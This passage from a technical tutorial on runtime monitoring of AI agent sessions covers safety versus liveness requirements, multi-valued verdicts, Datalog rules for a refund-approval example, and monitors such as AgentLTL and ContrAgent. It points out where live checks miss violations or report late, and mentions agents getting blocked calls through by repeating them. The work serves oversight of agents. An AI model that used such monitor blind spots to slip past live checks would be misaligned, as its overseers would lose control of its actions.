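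The word "every" causes this result. "The refund at position 3 is eventually confirmed" is monitorable, since the confirmation at position 4 makes the prefix good. Chen and colleagues describe a similar requirement, that a software component which has registered for an event eventually unregisters. A monitor can detect when this requirement is satisfied but never when it is violated. Rule C applies to each refund separately, so its "no violation" for the refund at position 3 is final from position 4 onward, while the requirement on all refunds stays open.

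"Confirmation within three events" is a safety requirement on unending traces. If the three events after a refund include no confirmation, the prefix is bad. In the refund run, the confirmation has to arrive at position 4, 5 or 6. The limit works only if events keep coming, so if the agent hangs right after the refund, the monitor never finds a violation. The rule's author must also decide what counts as an event. In the refund run's log, the supervisor's approval counts as one of the three events. Xiao and colleagues number only the agent's own actions, so a customer message or a tool result does not count toward the three.

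The requirement about citations and deletions combines safety and liveness. A deletion makes the prefix bad, so the requirement is not purely a liveness property. The agent can delete something at any time, so every prefix has a continuation that settles the verdict, which makes the requirement monitorable. A run in which the agent never deletes anything and never cites a source also violates the requirement, but none of its prefixes is bad, because the agent could still cite a source later. The requirement is therefore not purely a safety property either.

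| Requirement | When a prefix becomes bad | Kind | Monitorable on unending traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund before approval | at the first refund with no earlier approval | safety | yes |
| Every refund eventually confirmed | never | liveness | no |
| Confirmation within three events | after three events without one | safety | yes |
| Eventually a citation, never a deletion | at the first deletion | neither | yes |

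If a requirement is "monitorable", some verdict always remains reachable, but the term doesn't specify which one or whether the run will reach it. Chen and colleagues divide monitorable requirements into those where a monitor can detect only satisfaction, only violation, or both. Their tool Monic classifies temporal logic formulas this way, and they tested it on 97 standard patterns and six formulas of their own.

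The refinement helps to find mistakes. One of their examples requires a registered component to receive a notification before it unregisters. If the author puts a stray G in front of the formula, a monitor can no longer detect satisfaction, only violation. Both versions are monitorable under the older yes-or-no notion, so checking for that would not reveal the error. But the refinement does not distinguish "no refund before approval" from the requirement about citations and deletions, since a monitor can detect only violations of either. An author who wants to know whether a live monitor will catch *every* violation has to check whether the requirement is a safety property.

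A quick test is to imagine a run that breaks the requirement and look for an event after which nothing could have repaired it. If every violating run contains such an event, the requirement is a safety property. If the agent could have repaired some violating run right up to the end, no live rule will catch that violation in time.

### What a session-end event changes

Most agent runs do end. A session-end event makes every verdict final and can follow any prefix, so every requirement becomes monitorable, including the one that every refund is eventually confirmed. If the session-end event counts as part of the trace, the safety definition no longer distinguishes requirements either, because a finished run that violates a requirement is its own bad prefix. Requirements still differ in how long before the end their verdicts become final.

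In the refund run, the violation of "no refund before approval" is final at position 3, and the shop still has three events to react. "Every refund is eventually confirmed" holds, but this is final only at position 6, because until then the agent could have issued another refund. If a research agent never cites a source, the violation becomes final at the last event, when the agent can no longer add the citation.

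A rule with a deadline also depends on how it treats runs that end before the deadline passes. Suppose the agent has three events in which to confirm a refund, but the session ends after only one, with no confirmation. Under the usual temporal logic for finite traces, the run violates the requirement because the confirmation never came. A run can therefore break the deadline without having a bad prefix before the session-end event. If the shop wants to excuse such runs, the rule's author has to write the exception into the rule.

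A verdict can also become final earlier than the requirement alone would suggest, because some continuations are impossible. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) allowed each agent between 20 and 60 tool calls in its experiments, depending on task difficulty. If an agent has three calls left and still has to make five, it will certainly violate the requirement. If the shop withdraws the agent's access to email while a confirmation is pending, the prefix is already bad. A monitor can use such facts only if someone supplies them.

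### Enforceable is weaker than safety

AgentLTL is a language for rules about an agent's tool calls, based on temporal logic. The same rules can score a finished trace or check each proposed call before it executes. For the live check, Elkoussy and Perez need to select the rules that a prefix can break for good. They call a constraint κ *enforceable* if

there is a prefix u such that every trace that begins with u violates κ.

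This means κ has at least one bad prefix. Pure liveness constraints have none, so AgentLTL evaluates them only once the trace is finished.

Safety is a stricter condition because *every* violating run must have a bad prefix. The requirement about citations and deletions is enforceable, since a single deletion permanently violates it, but it is not a safety requirement. A run that deletes nothing and never cites a source violates it but passes the live check from start to finish.

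AgentLTL's built-in predicate `BranchCalled` has this shape. It takes a prescribed tool and a forbidden one, and holds if the agent calls the prescribed tool and never calls the forbidden one. By the definition above, this is not a safety constraint, because an agent that calls neither tool violates it without ever producing a bad prefix. Elkoussy and Perez nevertheless list it as an example of one. The evaluation of the finished trace covers all constraints and catches the omission, but an operator who relies on the live check alone will miss it.

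The paper's enforcement counts are also hard to reconcile with its definition of enforceability. Elkoussy and Perez sort their constraints into six layers and report how often the live check intervened for each layer, summed over seven models. The table compares these counts with what the printed definitions allow.

| Layer | Predicate | Holds if | Can a prefix be bad? | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
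| L1 | `BranchCalled` | the agent calls the prescribed tool and not the forbidden one | yes | 1,213 |
| L2 | `CalledWith` | some call to the tool has the given arguments | no | 61,111 |
| L3 | `InOrder` | the listed tools occur in this order, possibly with others in between | no | 62,811 |
| L4 | `Before` | the first call to one tool precedes the first call to another | yes | 0 |
| L5 | `CalledN` | the number of calls to a tool is exactly n | yes | 10,088 |
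| L6 | exact match | a call has exactly the given arguments | depends on whether the constraint fixes which call | 0 |

An agent can still make the call that `CalledWith` requires, or complete the sequence that `InOrder` requires, whatever it has done so far. Neither predicate has a bad prefix, so neither is enforceable by the paper's own definition. Yet their two layers account for about 92% of the interventions, while `Before`, which one early call can permanently violate, accounts for none.

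The paper does not explain how the live check evaluated these constraints on a prefix. The check probably did not make rule C's mistake of treating each prefix as a finished trace, because it would then have blocked every call before the last one in a required sequence. In the setting that produced the counts, an agent can get a blocked call through only by repeating it unchanged. Agents did so in about 1% of the L3 interventions, yet they passed 51% to 91% of the sequence checks, depending on the model.

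A sample output in the paper suggests another explanation for L3. It labels as L3 a constraint that only compares the positions of calls to two tools, which is a `Before` check and does have bad prefixes. This would not explain L2, where the live check may have been stricter than the printed one, for example by blocking any call whose arguments differ from the prescribed ones. Until the cause is known, the counts measure how often the monitor intervened, which may differ from how often an agent had made a violation unavoidable. More than three quarters of the L2 and L3 interventions came from one model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

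The two ordering predicates give different results if the agent in the refund run issues a second refund on order 17 after the approval. `InOrder(approval, refund)` becomes true because the trace now contains an approval followed by a refund, even though the agent paid the first refund without approval. `Before(approval, refund)` remains false, as it became permanently false at position 3. A live check on order should therefore be written as a prohibition, such as "no refund without an earlier approval", because a rule that only requires a correct sequence somewhere in the trace can always be satisfied later.

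### When live and final verdicts agree

Xiao and colleagues prove a result about when an operator can rely on live verdicts alone. Their system, ContrAgent, checks an agent against *contracts*. A contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee may be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

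During a session, ContrAgent's verdict on a prefix is a failure if the prefix is bad for the guarantee and not bad for the assumption. At the end, the verdict is a failure if the complete trace satisfies the assumption and violates the guarantee. Their Proposition 1 connects the two:

*If a complete trace satisfies the assumption and the guarantee is a safety requirement, the verdict at the end is a failure if and only if the verdict on some prefix was a failure.*

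To prove this, suppose the verdict at the end is a failure. The trace then violates the guarantee, and because the guarantee is a safety requirement, some prefix of the trace is bad for it. That prefix is not bad for the assumption, since the complete trace begins with it and satisfies the assumption. So the verdict on this prefix was already a failure. Conversely, if the verdict on some prefix was a failure, every trace that begins with that prefix violates the guarantee, including the complete trace.

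Only the first half of the proof uses safety, and that half fails for open-ended follow-ups. If the guarantee is that every refund is eventually confirmed, a session that ends with an unconfirmed refund gets a final verdict of failure, although no prefix was bad. The second half still holds. For open-ended follow-ups, a live monitor of this kind therefore raises no false alarms but can miss violations, so the operator has to add a check at the end of the session. Rule C, by contrast, misses no violations but raises false alarms.

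A failure verdict also depends on the contract's assumption, which may fail later in the run. Suppose a contract assumes that the approval service never goes down, and guarantees that no refund precedes its approval. The agent issues an unapproved refund at position 3, and the live verdict is a failure. At position 10 the service goes down. The assumption has now failed, so the contract no longer binds the agent and the verdict at the end is not a failure. The finding that the agent paid without approval was final at position 3, but the finding that it was at fault was provisional. If the assumption depends on later observations, Xiao and colleagues treat the attribution of a failure as conditional until the trace is complete. A Datalog rule with an exemption for outages behaves the same way unless it counts only outages before the refund.

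People can also accidentally write requirements that don't meet the safety condition. One example from Xiao and colleagues is a guarantee that forbids refunds before an approval, limits refunds to 42 dollars, and requires an approval to occur. A proposed refund of 50 dollars violates it immediately. A session in which the customer only asks about opening hours also violates it, but only when the session ends, because no approval occurred.

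The standard "until" operator of temporal logic produces this effect. "No refund *until* approval" holds only if an approval eventually comes, while the variant "weak until" does not require one. AgentLTL offers both operators, but its `Before` predicate is false if either tool is never called, so `Before(approval, refund)` also fails on the session about opening hours. Rule B reports nothing there because it checks for an approval only if there is a refund.

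Even for a safety guarantee, a monitor may report a violation later than the first bad prefix. ContrAgent's live monitor keeps a formula for what the rest of the session must satisfy, updates it after each event, and reports a permanent violation when it simplifies to "false". Suppose a guarantee requires a confirmation after every refund but forbids confirmations once the order is closed, and the order closes while a confirmation is pending. The remaining formula both requires and forbids a confirmation, so nothing can satisfy it, but a simplifier may not detect the contradiction. Xiao and colleagues note that their monitor's reports of permanent violations are always correct but can come late. Proposition 1 concerns the exact verdicts, so an operator who needs the earliest possible warning should also test how quickly the monitor reaches them.

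## Reporting verdicts with three or four values

At position 3 of the refund run, rules B and C both report a violation. Rule B's violation is final, while rule C's disappears one event later. An operator cannot tell the two alerts apart, because a plain Datalog rule either derives a violation or does not. Runtime verification tools solve this by adding verdicts for requirements that are still open.

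### True, false and inconclusive

The simplest scheme adds one verdict. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define LTL₃, which uses the formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of G and F. On a prefix u, a requirement has the value

- *true* if every continuation of u satisfies it;
- *false* if no continuation of u satisfies it;
- *inconclusive*, written "?", otherwise.

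Good prefixes therefore get "true", bad prefixes get "false", and all others get "?". Bauer and colleagues argue for the third value using the requirement that some bad event must not happen before a program calls its `init` function. The requirement is permanently false if the bad event comes first and permanently true if the call comes first. Before either happens, a two-valued monitor still has to output "true" or "false", so its reader can't tell whether the program has met the requirement or just hasn't broken it yet.

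Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, state two demands on any such scheme:

- *Impartiality*: a monitor outputs "true" or "false" only if no continuation would lead to a different verdict.
- *Anticipation*: once all continuations lead to the same verdict, the monitor outputs it.

Anticipation rules out a monitor that always outputs "?", which is impartial but useless. Rule C breaks impartiality at position 3 by reporting a violation that the next event removes. No two-valued scheme can be impartial, since it must output "true" or "false" even while the outcome is open. A monitor that meets both requirements outputs "false" on exactly the bad prefixes, starting with the shortest one, and "true" on exactly the good ones, as LTL₃ does.

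### Four values

For many requirements, "?" is too coarse. On an unending trace, "every refund is eventually confirmed" has the value "?" after every prefix, whether or not a customer is waiting for a confirmation. Bauer and colleagues also want a requirement and its negation to have opposite values. LTL₃ doesn't satisfy this condition because the negation of an inconclusive requirement is also inconclusive.

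Their solution, RV-LTL, keeps "true" and "false" and splits "?" in two. If LTL₃ gives "?", RV-LTL evaluates the prefix as though it were the complete trace. The verdict is "presumably true" if the prefix satisfies the requirement and "presumably false" if it doesn't. For example, the verdict is "presumably false" for a prefix that ends with an unanswered request and "presumably true" for one that ends with the answer.

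For traces that end, the two middle values have an exact meaning. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, use a scheme that depends on two questions about the prefix:

| Verdict | If the run ended now, would it satisfy the requirement? | Could an extension change that? |
|---|---|---|
| finally satisfied | yes | no |
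| currently satisfied | yes | yes |
| currently violated | no | yes |
| finally violated | no | no |

"Currently violated" is not a prediction. It gives the verdict that the run would receive if it stopped at this point.

The symbol ⊥ₚ has different meanings in the original papers. Bauer and colleagues use it for "presumably false", a verdict that can still change, while Xiao and colleagues use it for "permanently violated", which is final.

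### The refund run under each scheme

The table gives the verdicts on the whole run for the requirements behind rule B (no refund before approval) and rule C (every refund eventually confirmed). The three-valued columns apply the LTL₃ definition to runs that end with a session-end event.

| Events so far | B, two values | B, three | B, four | C, two values | C, three | C, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
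| 1–2 | no violation | ? | currently satisfied | no violation | ? | currently satisfied |
| 3 (refund) | violation | false | finally violated | violation | ? | currently violated |
| 4–5 | violation | false | finally violated | no violation | ? | currently satisfied |
| 6 (session end) | violation | false | finally violated | no violation | true | finally satisfied |

With two values, the operator gets two identical alerts at position 3, and one of them later disappears without explanation. With three values, the only alert at position 3 is rule B's, and the operator can act on it at once because it is final. But rule C's column shows "?" from the first event to the fifth, so the operator can't see that a customer is waiting for a confirmation at position 3. The four-valued column shows this, and also that the customer is no longer waiting by position 4.

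If the shop tracks each refund separately, it can also close the case of the refund at position 3 as soon as the confirmation arrives, while the session continues.

### Three predicates in Datalog

A Datalog program can report the same distinctions if it has a separate predicate for each kind of conclusion. The rules below define these predicates, whose first argument is the name of the requirement, `b` or `c`. They reuse the helpers `approved_before` and `confirmed_after`.

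```
% Violated if the run ended now
violated_now(b, T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), not approved_before(T, O).
violated_now(c, T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), not confirmed_after(T, O).
```

% Violated in every extension
violated_finally(b, T, O) :- violated_now(b, T, O).
violated_finally(c, T, O) :- violated_now(c, T, O), session_end(_).

% Obligation pending
pending(R, T, O) :- violated_now(R, T, O), not violated_finally(R, T, O).
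```

At position 3, the engine derives `violated_now` for both requirements, along with `violated_finally(b, 3, 17)` and `pending(c, 3, 17)`. At position 4, the confirmation removes `violated_now(c, 3, 17)` and `pending(c, 3, 17)`. If the agent never sent the confirmation, the session-end event would replace `pending(c, 3, 17)` with `violated_finally(c, 3, 17)`.

Only `violated_finally` passes the polarity test, because each of its rules checks for missing events in a closed interval. The other two predicates are supposed to change, and an alert built on them should make that clear.

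These predicates determine the four-valued verdict on the whole run. The run is finally violated if `violated_finally` holds for any refund. Otherwise, it is currently violated if any obligation is pending. If neither applies, it is currently satisfied until the session ends and finally satisfied afterwards. This works for rules B and C because what happens to one refund doesn't limit what the agent can do about another.

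### Statements about every extension

The person who wrote the rules worked out that a missing confirmation becomes final only when the session ends, and wrote this into the second rule for `violated_finally`. The engine did not derive it, because a Datalog rule can only refer to facts in the database, and "violated in every extension" is a statement about traces that don't exist yet.

The author can easily make mistakes when requirements interact. Suppose the shop forbids confirmations on closed orders, and an order closes while its confirmation is pending. A program that checks the two requirements separately reports an open verdict until the session ends.

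The verdict on an "or" can't always be worked out from the verdicts on its two halves. Before the first event of an unending run, "the run eventually contains a refund" is inconclusive, and so is "the run eventually contains an event that is not a refund". Joined by "or", they are true, because any event satisfies one or the other. But "the run eventually contains a refund or eventually contains an approval" is inconclusive, although its halves are also both inconclusive. No truth table for "or" can give both results. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) therefore treats "?" as the absence of a truth value and combines sets of traces instead. For an "or", its method collects all complete traces that satisfy either half, then adds every prefix whose continuations all belong to that collection.

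#### Automata

An automaton reduces the question about futures to checking a finite table. It has a fixed set of states, and the table gives the next state for each current state and kind of event. A state is accepting if a run that stops there satisfies the requirement. For rule B and a single order, three states are enough: `n` (no approval yet), `a` (approved) and `v` (refunded without approval).

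```
step(n, approval, a).   step(n, refund, v).
step(a, approval, a).   step(a, refund, a).
step(v, approval, v).   step(v, refund, v).
accepting(n).           accepting(a).

can_recover(Q) :- accepting(Q).
can_recover(Q) :- step(Q, _, R), can_recover(R).
violated_finally(T, O) :- state(T, O, Q), not can_recover(Q).
```

Here `state(T, O, Q)` means that order O is in state Q after event T. A recursive rule without `not` can compute it by following `step` from one event to the next. Events of other kinds leave the state unchanged. No path leads from `v` to an accepting state, so when an order is in state `v`, its violation of the requirement is final.

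The `not` in the last rule is safe because `can_recover` depends only on `step` and `accepting`, and the author completes both tables before the run begins. The closed-world assumption is therefore sound for these tables, even though the trace is unfinished.

The same kind of search gives all four verdicts. An accepting state is finally satisfied if only accepting states are reachable from it, and currently satisfied otherwise. A non-accepting state is finally violated if no accepting state is reachable, and currently violated otherwise. In rule B's automaton, `n` is currently satisfied and `a` is finally satisfied. Rule C's automaton needs two states, "nothing waiting" and "confirmation waiting". Each is reachable from the other, so neither gives a final verdict.

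#### Progression

ContrAgent instead uses progression, which needs no table. After each event, progression rewrites the requirement into what the rest of the run has to satisfy. After the refund at position 3, rule C's requirement becomes "a confirmation eventually comes, and every later refund is eventually confirmed". The confirmation at position 4 removes the first condition.

The algorithm of Winkler and colleagues rewrites the requirement twice for each event. One version assumes the run ends here and shows whether the run satisfies the requirement so far. The other assumes the run continues. If the run violates the requirement so far, a solver checks whether any continuation can satisfy the second version, and if none can, the violation is final. If the run satisfies the requirement so far, the solver checks in the same way whether any continuation can violate it. A safety requirement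 such as rule B's is never "currently violated", so the monitor can skip the first check.

Some monitors, such as ContrAgent's, save computation by leaving out the solver. They report a violation only once the remaining formula simplifies to "false", so their reports can come late. Amjad and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that progression produces exactly the same verdicts as LTL₃ if the monitor recognises every formula that is always true or always false. A simplifier that works one step at a time misses some of these formulas. For example, "the next event is a refund or the next event is not a refund" is true on any unending trace, but the simplifier doesn't reduce it to "true" until the next event arrives.

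#### How the two methods compare

Winkler and colleagues tested both methods on two sets of formula-trace pairs, using formulas without arithmetic. One set of 4,471 pairs came from a program synthesis competition. The other had 3,637 pairs, with formulas mined from real business logs. Each run had a 180-second time limit. They also tried a combined method that uses progression for the first events while a separate thread builds the automaton, then switches to the automaton.

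Progression finished 18% more of the problems than automata did, and the combined method about 30% more. Where both basic methods finished, automata were about twice as fast. On the business logs, automata finished 2,621 problems, progression 3,535 and the combined method 3,577. All methods gave the same verdicts.

When automata failed, it was almost always while the monitor was still building the table, whose size can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. In every case where progression ran out of time and automata did not, the last verdict was final, probably because proving that no suitable continuation exists is harder than finding one.

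These results don't show that a shop with a few short rules should prefer progression, because the business formulas joined all the rules mined from a log into one large requirement. When Bauer and colleagues built automata for a standard collection of specification patterns, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. A shop also builds each automaton only once and reuses it in every session. Progression becomes attractive when the shop wants to monitor all its rules as one requirement, which it must do to detect conflicts such as the closed order as early as possible.

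When a requirement involves arithmetic, a plain automaton can fail to detect that a violation is final. Suppose the refund total on an order has to grow at every step and equal exactly 2 dollars at some point. If it jumps from 0 to 3, the violation is final, because the total isn't allowed to drop back to 2. A plain automaton treats "the total grew" and "the total equals 2" as unrelated yes-or-no facts, so it still has a path to an accepting state and gives "currently violated". ContrAgent would also leave such a requirement open until the session ends, because it keeps its running totals outside the formulas.

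Extended automata can handle these cases, but building them often doesn't finish. On 36 arithmetic problems from the literature, progression finished 32, extended automata 19 and an older tool 10. The sample is small, but progression finished every problem that the others did. No method can handle every case, since monitoring with arithmetic is undecidable in general. Progression and extended automata always terminate if each constraint only compares two rational quantities, or one such quantity with a constant. This covers a cap on each refund, but not a rule that adds up amounts.

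#### Limits for requirements about objects

Requirements in Datalog also refer to objects such as orders and supervisors, so they use the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". In *On the feasibility of checking temporal integrity constraints*, Chomicki and Niwinski studied how such quantifiers affect checking temporal constraints on databases. A single quantifier inside a temporal operator makes the problem undecidable. If all quantifiers are "for every" and stand outside the temporal operators, checking takes exponential time.

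"For every order, a refund never comes before an approval" has the feasible form, because the author can state the temporal part for one order at a time. "At every moment, there is a supervisor on duty" puts a quantifier inside "always". Datalog can easily evaluate the second requirement on the events recorded so far, so the difficulty comes entirely from the possible futures. The result concerns the whole class of such requirements, so an author may still be able to settle a particular one by hand. If the shop has a fixed list of three supervisors, the author can replace "there is a supervisor on duty" with "the first, the second or the third is on duty", which needs no quantifier.

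### ContrAgent's three values

ContrAgent computes the four-valued verdicts internally but reports a different set of three. During a session, the value of a contract is

- *idle* if the assumption is finally violated;
- *fail* if the guarantee is finally violated and the assumption is not;
- *active* otherwise.

At the end of the session the provisional verdicts become final, and the same three conditions apply to the complete trace. If the assumption holds throughout, the values depend on the guarantee as follows:

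| Guarantee on the trace so far | Value during the session | Value if the session ends here |
|---|---|---|
| finally satisfied | active | active |
| currently satisfied | active | active |
| currently violated | active | fail |
| finally violated | fail | fail |

A contract that requires a confirmation after every refund and makes no assumption is active throughout the refund run. If the agent never sends the confirmation, the contract is still active at position 5 and changes to fail when the session ends. An operator who sees only "active" gets no warning. Xiao and colleagues point out that an active contract may have a pending obligation, so a useful display would also show the four-valued verdict on the guarantee. After the session, "active" means that the agent kept the contract.

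The three values are ordered, with fail lowest and idle highest, so that ContrAgent can summarise many contracts in two verdicts. The agent's verdict is the lowest value among the contracts, and the environment's verdict is the highest. If one contract fails and the assumption of another breaks, the summary shows both problems. "Idle" ranks highest only for this purpose, and it doesn't mean the agent did well.

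### Other kinds of "unknown"

Datalog engines and databases also have third values, but these do not mean that a run is unfinished. One comes from the *well-founded semantics*, which gives a meaning to programs that are not stratified. The two earlier rules, which allow a request if it is not blocked and block it if it is not allowed, are an example. For a request on order 17, the engine first treats both negated conditions as true and derives `allowed(17)` and `blocked(17)`. It then evaluates the negated conditions against this result, so both fail and it derives neither. Repeating these steps alternates between the two results, so `allowed(17)` and `blocked(17)` are both *undefined*.

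The undefined value comes from a cycle through `not`, and it can remain when the log is complete. Stratified programs never produce it, so rules A, B and C have no undefined conclusions on any prefix.

Missing data is another source of uncertainty. If the approval log was offline for the first two events of the refund run, the record doesn't show whether the refund was approved beforehand. SQL databases mark a missing entry as `NULL`, and comparing it with anything gives *unknown*. Plain Datalog has no such marker, so rule B would report a violation.

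| Value | Cause | What settles it | After the session ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| inconclusive | the run is unfinished | later events, or the end of the session | gone |
| undefined | a cycle through `not` | a change to the rules, or facts that break the cycle | may remain |
| unknown | lost or blank data | recovery of the data | may remain |

A program that uses one predicate for all three will mishandle some of them. When a session ends, a pending confirmation should become a violation, but a gap in the approval log should not, because the agent may have had the approval.

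### Runs that end and runs that don't

LTL₃ compares a prefix with infinite traces, while the four-valued scheme of Winkler and colleagues compares it with finite ones. Amjad and colleagues argue for infinite traces even though a monitor only ever receives finitely many events. In their view, the system keeps running after observation stops, so a logic for completed finite traces misdescribes a prefix. Infinite traces also let a requirement keep the meaning it had when engineers designed the system. They prove that LTL₃ and ordinary LTL correspond so closely that LTL₃ is just another way of presenting the same logic.

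A further advantage of unending traces is that another event always comes. "At least one more event follows the refund" is therefore true as soon as the refund occurs. On finite traces, it is currently violated until the next event arrives, since the run might stop first. If runs may be finite or infinite, only trivial requirements guarantee a final verdict after finitely many events in every run, a result that Amjad and colleagues take from earlier work by Aceto and others. If all runs are infinite, some useful requirements also guarantee one, such as a requirement that concerns only the next two events.

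The drawback is that "every refund is eventually confirmed" never gets a verdict other than "?". RV-LTL gives presumptive values instead, but Amjad and colleagues object that these are not guaranteed to be sound. The objection is fair for an unending trace, because RV-LTL reaches "presumably false" by evaluating the prefix as if it were a finished trace.

The objection is much weaker for an agent session because the session does end. "Currently violated" is exactly the verdict that the shop would record if it closed the session now. Winkler and colleagues also note that every requirement is monitorable on finite traces. Assuming that another event will follow is risky, since an agent can crash right after paying a refund.

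Finite traces are therefore better for the refund run and for most agent sessions, as long as the recorder reliably logs the end. An unending trace correctly describes an agent that runs as a permanent service, but open-ended follow-ups then never get a final verdict on the service as a whole. The operator can still get useful verdicts by dividing the service's work into cases that end, such as one per order, and monitoring each as a finite trace.

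## Rewriting rules so that violations are only ever added

Rule B's violations are final, so the shop can act on them at once. There are seven ways to rewrite rules A and C so that their violations are final too. Most have the drawback of tightening the requirement or delaying the report, and one can make a false alarm permanent.

### Bound the negation to the past

Rule A's `not` covers the whole trace, although its author may have meant only the part before the refund. Comparing positions fixes this:

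```
% Before (rule A)
approved(O) :- approval(_, O).
violation_a(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), not approved(O).
% After (rule B)
approved_before(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), approval(S, O), S < T.
violation_b(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), not approved_before(T, O).
```

In the refund run, the old rule reports a violation at positions 3 and 4 and withdraws it at position 5. The new rule reports it at position 3 and keeps it. The new rule matches the shop's policy if the shop always required approval before payment, but is stricter than the policy if the shop accepts approval afterwards.

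Facts about roles and classifications need positions too. Suppose only a supervisor's approval counts, and the database holds a plain list of supervisors:

```
% Before
valid_approval(S, O) :- approval_by(S, O, P), supervisor(P).
% After
demoted_between(R, S, P) :- promoted(R, P), approval_by(S, _, P), demoted(D, P), R < D, D < S.
supervisor_at(S, P) :- approval_by(S, _, P), promoted(R, P), R < S, not demoted_between(R, S, P).
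valid_approval(S, O) :- approval_by(S, O, P), supervisor_at(S, P).
```

With the plain list of supervisors, promoting a clerk mid-run makes the clerk's earlier approvals valid, so the violations on those orders disappear. If each promotion is recorded with its position in the run, it affects only later approvals. Anyone who was a supervisor before the run started is recorded as promoted at position 0.

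Outside code can hide the same problem. One FORGE policy that Palumbo and colleagues print lets an agent read a file if the agent's clearance is at least `file_security_level(path)`. If that function returns the file's current classification, the live check is correct, but an auditor who re-runs the policy after someone reclassifies the file may get a different verdict.

### Proof that such rules never retract

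The proof needs a name for the form these rules share. Give every derived predicate one argument that holds a position, and call this its *date*. A recorded fact's date is the position of its event, and tables that the author completes before the run have date 0. A program is *past-bounded* if every rule meets two conditions:

- the head's date is the position of an event that a positive condition in the body requires;
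- no condition in the body, with or without `not`, has a later date than the head.

Rule B is past-bounded, because both of its heads are dated T and the approval has an earlier date S. Rule A is not, because `approved(O)` has no date. Rule C is not either, because `confirmed_after(T, O)` is dated T but depends on a later confirmation.

The proof also makes four assumptions about the record:

1. The recorder only adds facts. It never changes or deletes one.
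2. Each event gets the next free position, and the recorder writes all of its facts before the engine evaluates the rules.
3. Every fact that can change during the run, including roles and classifications, has a position.
4. Any outside code that the rules call always returns the same result for the same arguments.

*Claim.* Let u be a prefix with n events and w an extension of u. A stratified, past-bounded program derives the same facts dated n or earlier whether it runs on u or on w.

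*Proof.* The recorded facts with dates up to n are the same in both databases, because w only adds events at positions after n. The rest is an induction over the strata. Assume that the claim holds for every stratum below Pᵢ, and compare the engine's passes through Pᵢ on the two databases. Before the first pass, neither has produced any facts from this stratum. Suppose that after k passes both have produced the same facts with dates up to n, and take any instance of a rule whose head has a date of at most n. All of its conditions then have dates up to n as well. The positive conditions are recorded facts, facts from lower strata, or facts from the first k passes, and in each case the two databases agree. The negated conditions concern lower strata, which are complete and agree by the first assumption of the induction. The rule instance therefore fires on both databases in pass k + 1 or on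 neither. ∎

The date of every violation on u is the position of an event in u, so it is at most n. By the claim, the engine also derives the violation on w. So Viol(u) ⊆ Viol(w), which is the definition of monotone in the trace.

Negation usually invalidates this kind of argument, because a new fact can make a negated condition false. That can't happen here, because only a fact dated n or earlier could make the condition false, and no new fact is dated that early.

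No violation dated up to n can appear later, so "no violation" is also final for those dates. The polarity test does not guarantee this, because it checks only the negated conditions.

The head's date doesn't have to be the position of the refund. The earlier rule about chargebacks dates its violation by the refund, although the chargeback comes later. Its author can date it by the chargeback instead:

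```
violation_d(S, O) :- chargeback(S, O), issue_refund(T, O, _), T < S.
```

The rule is now past-bounded. The same technique works whenever a recorded event completes the violation, and the rewritings of rule C depend on it.

### Past-time operators as recursive rules

Every safety requirement is equivalent to one of the form "at every event, some condition on the past holds". Roşu proves this for finite traces, infinite traces and mixtures of the two in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012). Let P be the set of prefixes that are not bad. If a run satisfies the requirement, all its prefixes are in P, and if it violates the requirement, some prefix is bad and therefore outside P. The requirement is therefore equivalent to "every prefix is in P", and whether a prefix is in P depends only on events that have already happened.

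This shows that a suitable condition exists, but not that anyone can write it down. Roşu also shows that there are as many safety requirements as real numbers, so no language can express them all, and that monitoring a safety requirement can be arbitrarily hard.

For requirements in temporal logic, the condition can always be a formula. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) states that an LTL requirement is a safety requirement if and only if it can be written as G α, where α uses only past-time operators. The paper credits this result to Chang, Manna and Pnueli and to Thomas. The result belongs to a line of work that began with Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck's *The glory of the past* (1985). According to *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023), the three introduced a classification of temporal requirements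 with one safety class and five "progress" classes.

Rule authors should write the past condition directly instead of translating a formula about the future. Zuck's doctoral thesis gives the full proof of the normal form for the whole classification, which goes through an automaton and a regular expression. *A Simple Rewrite System for the Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) describes the resulting growth in formula size as non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it.

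Four past-time operators cover most needs:

- Y φ, "previously φ": φ held at the preceding event.
- O φ, "once φ": φ holds now or held at some earlier event.
- H φ, "historically φ": φ holds now and held at every earlier event.
- φ S ψ, "φ since ψ": ψ held at some event, now or earlier, and φ has held at every event after it up to now.

For a single order, the requirement behind rule B is G(refund → O approval). *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) uses this pattern for five classes of agent action, including deleting data, moving money and sending information out. In Roşu's example, a system may accept a command only from a user who has logged in and has not logged out since. This requirement needs the "since" operator: G(command → (¬logout S login)).

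These operators suit Datalog because an engine can compute each one from the current event and the previous one. Havelund and Roşu give the equations in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*. "φ since ψ" holds at an event if ψ holds there, or if φ holds there and "φ since ψ" held at the previous event. *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) gives the same equivalence, which translates directly into two Datalog rules. The recorder adds a fact `event(N)` for each position N that it fills.

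```
since(N) :- psi(N).
since(N) :- phi(N), since(M), event(N), N = M + 1.
```

"Once" uses the same pair of rules without `phi(N)`. "Historically" holds at position 1 if the condition holds there, and at each later position `N` if `phi(N)` holds and "historically" holds at the position before it. "Previously" needs only `N = M + 1`.

The shop can use "since" to close a gap in rule B, which lets one approval cover any number of refunds. The stricter requirement is that an approval has arrived since the last refund on the order:

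```
refund_at(N, O) :- issue_refund(N, O, _).
unspent(N, O) :- approval(N, O).
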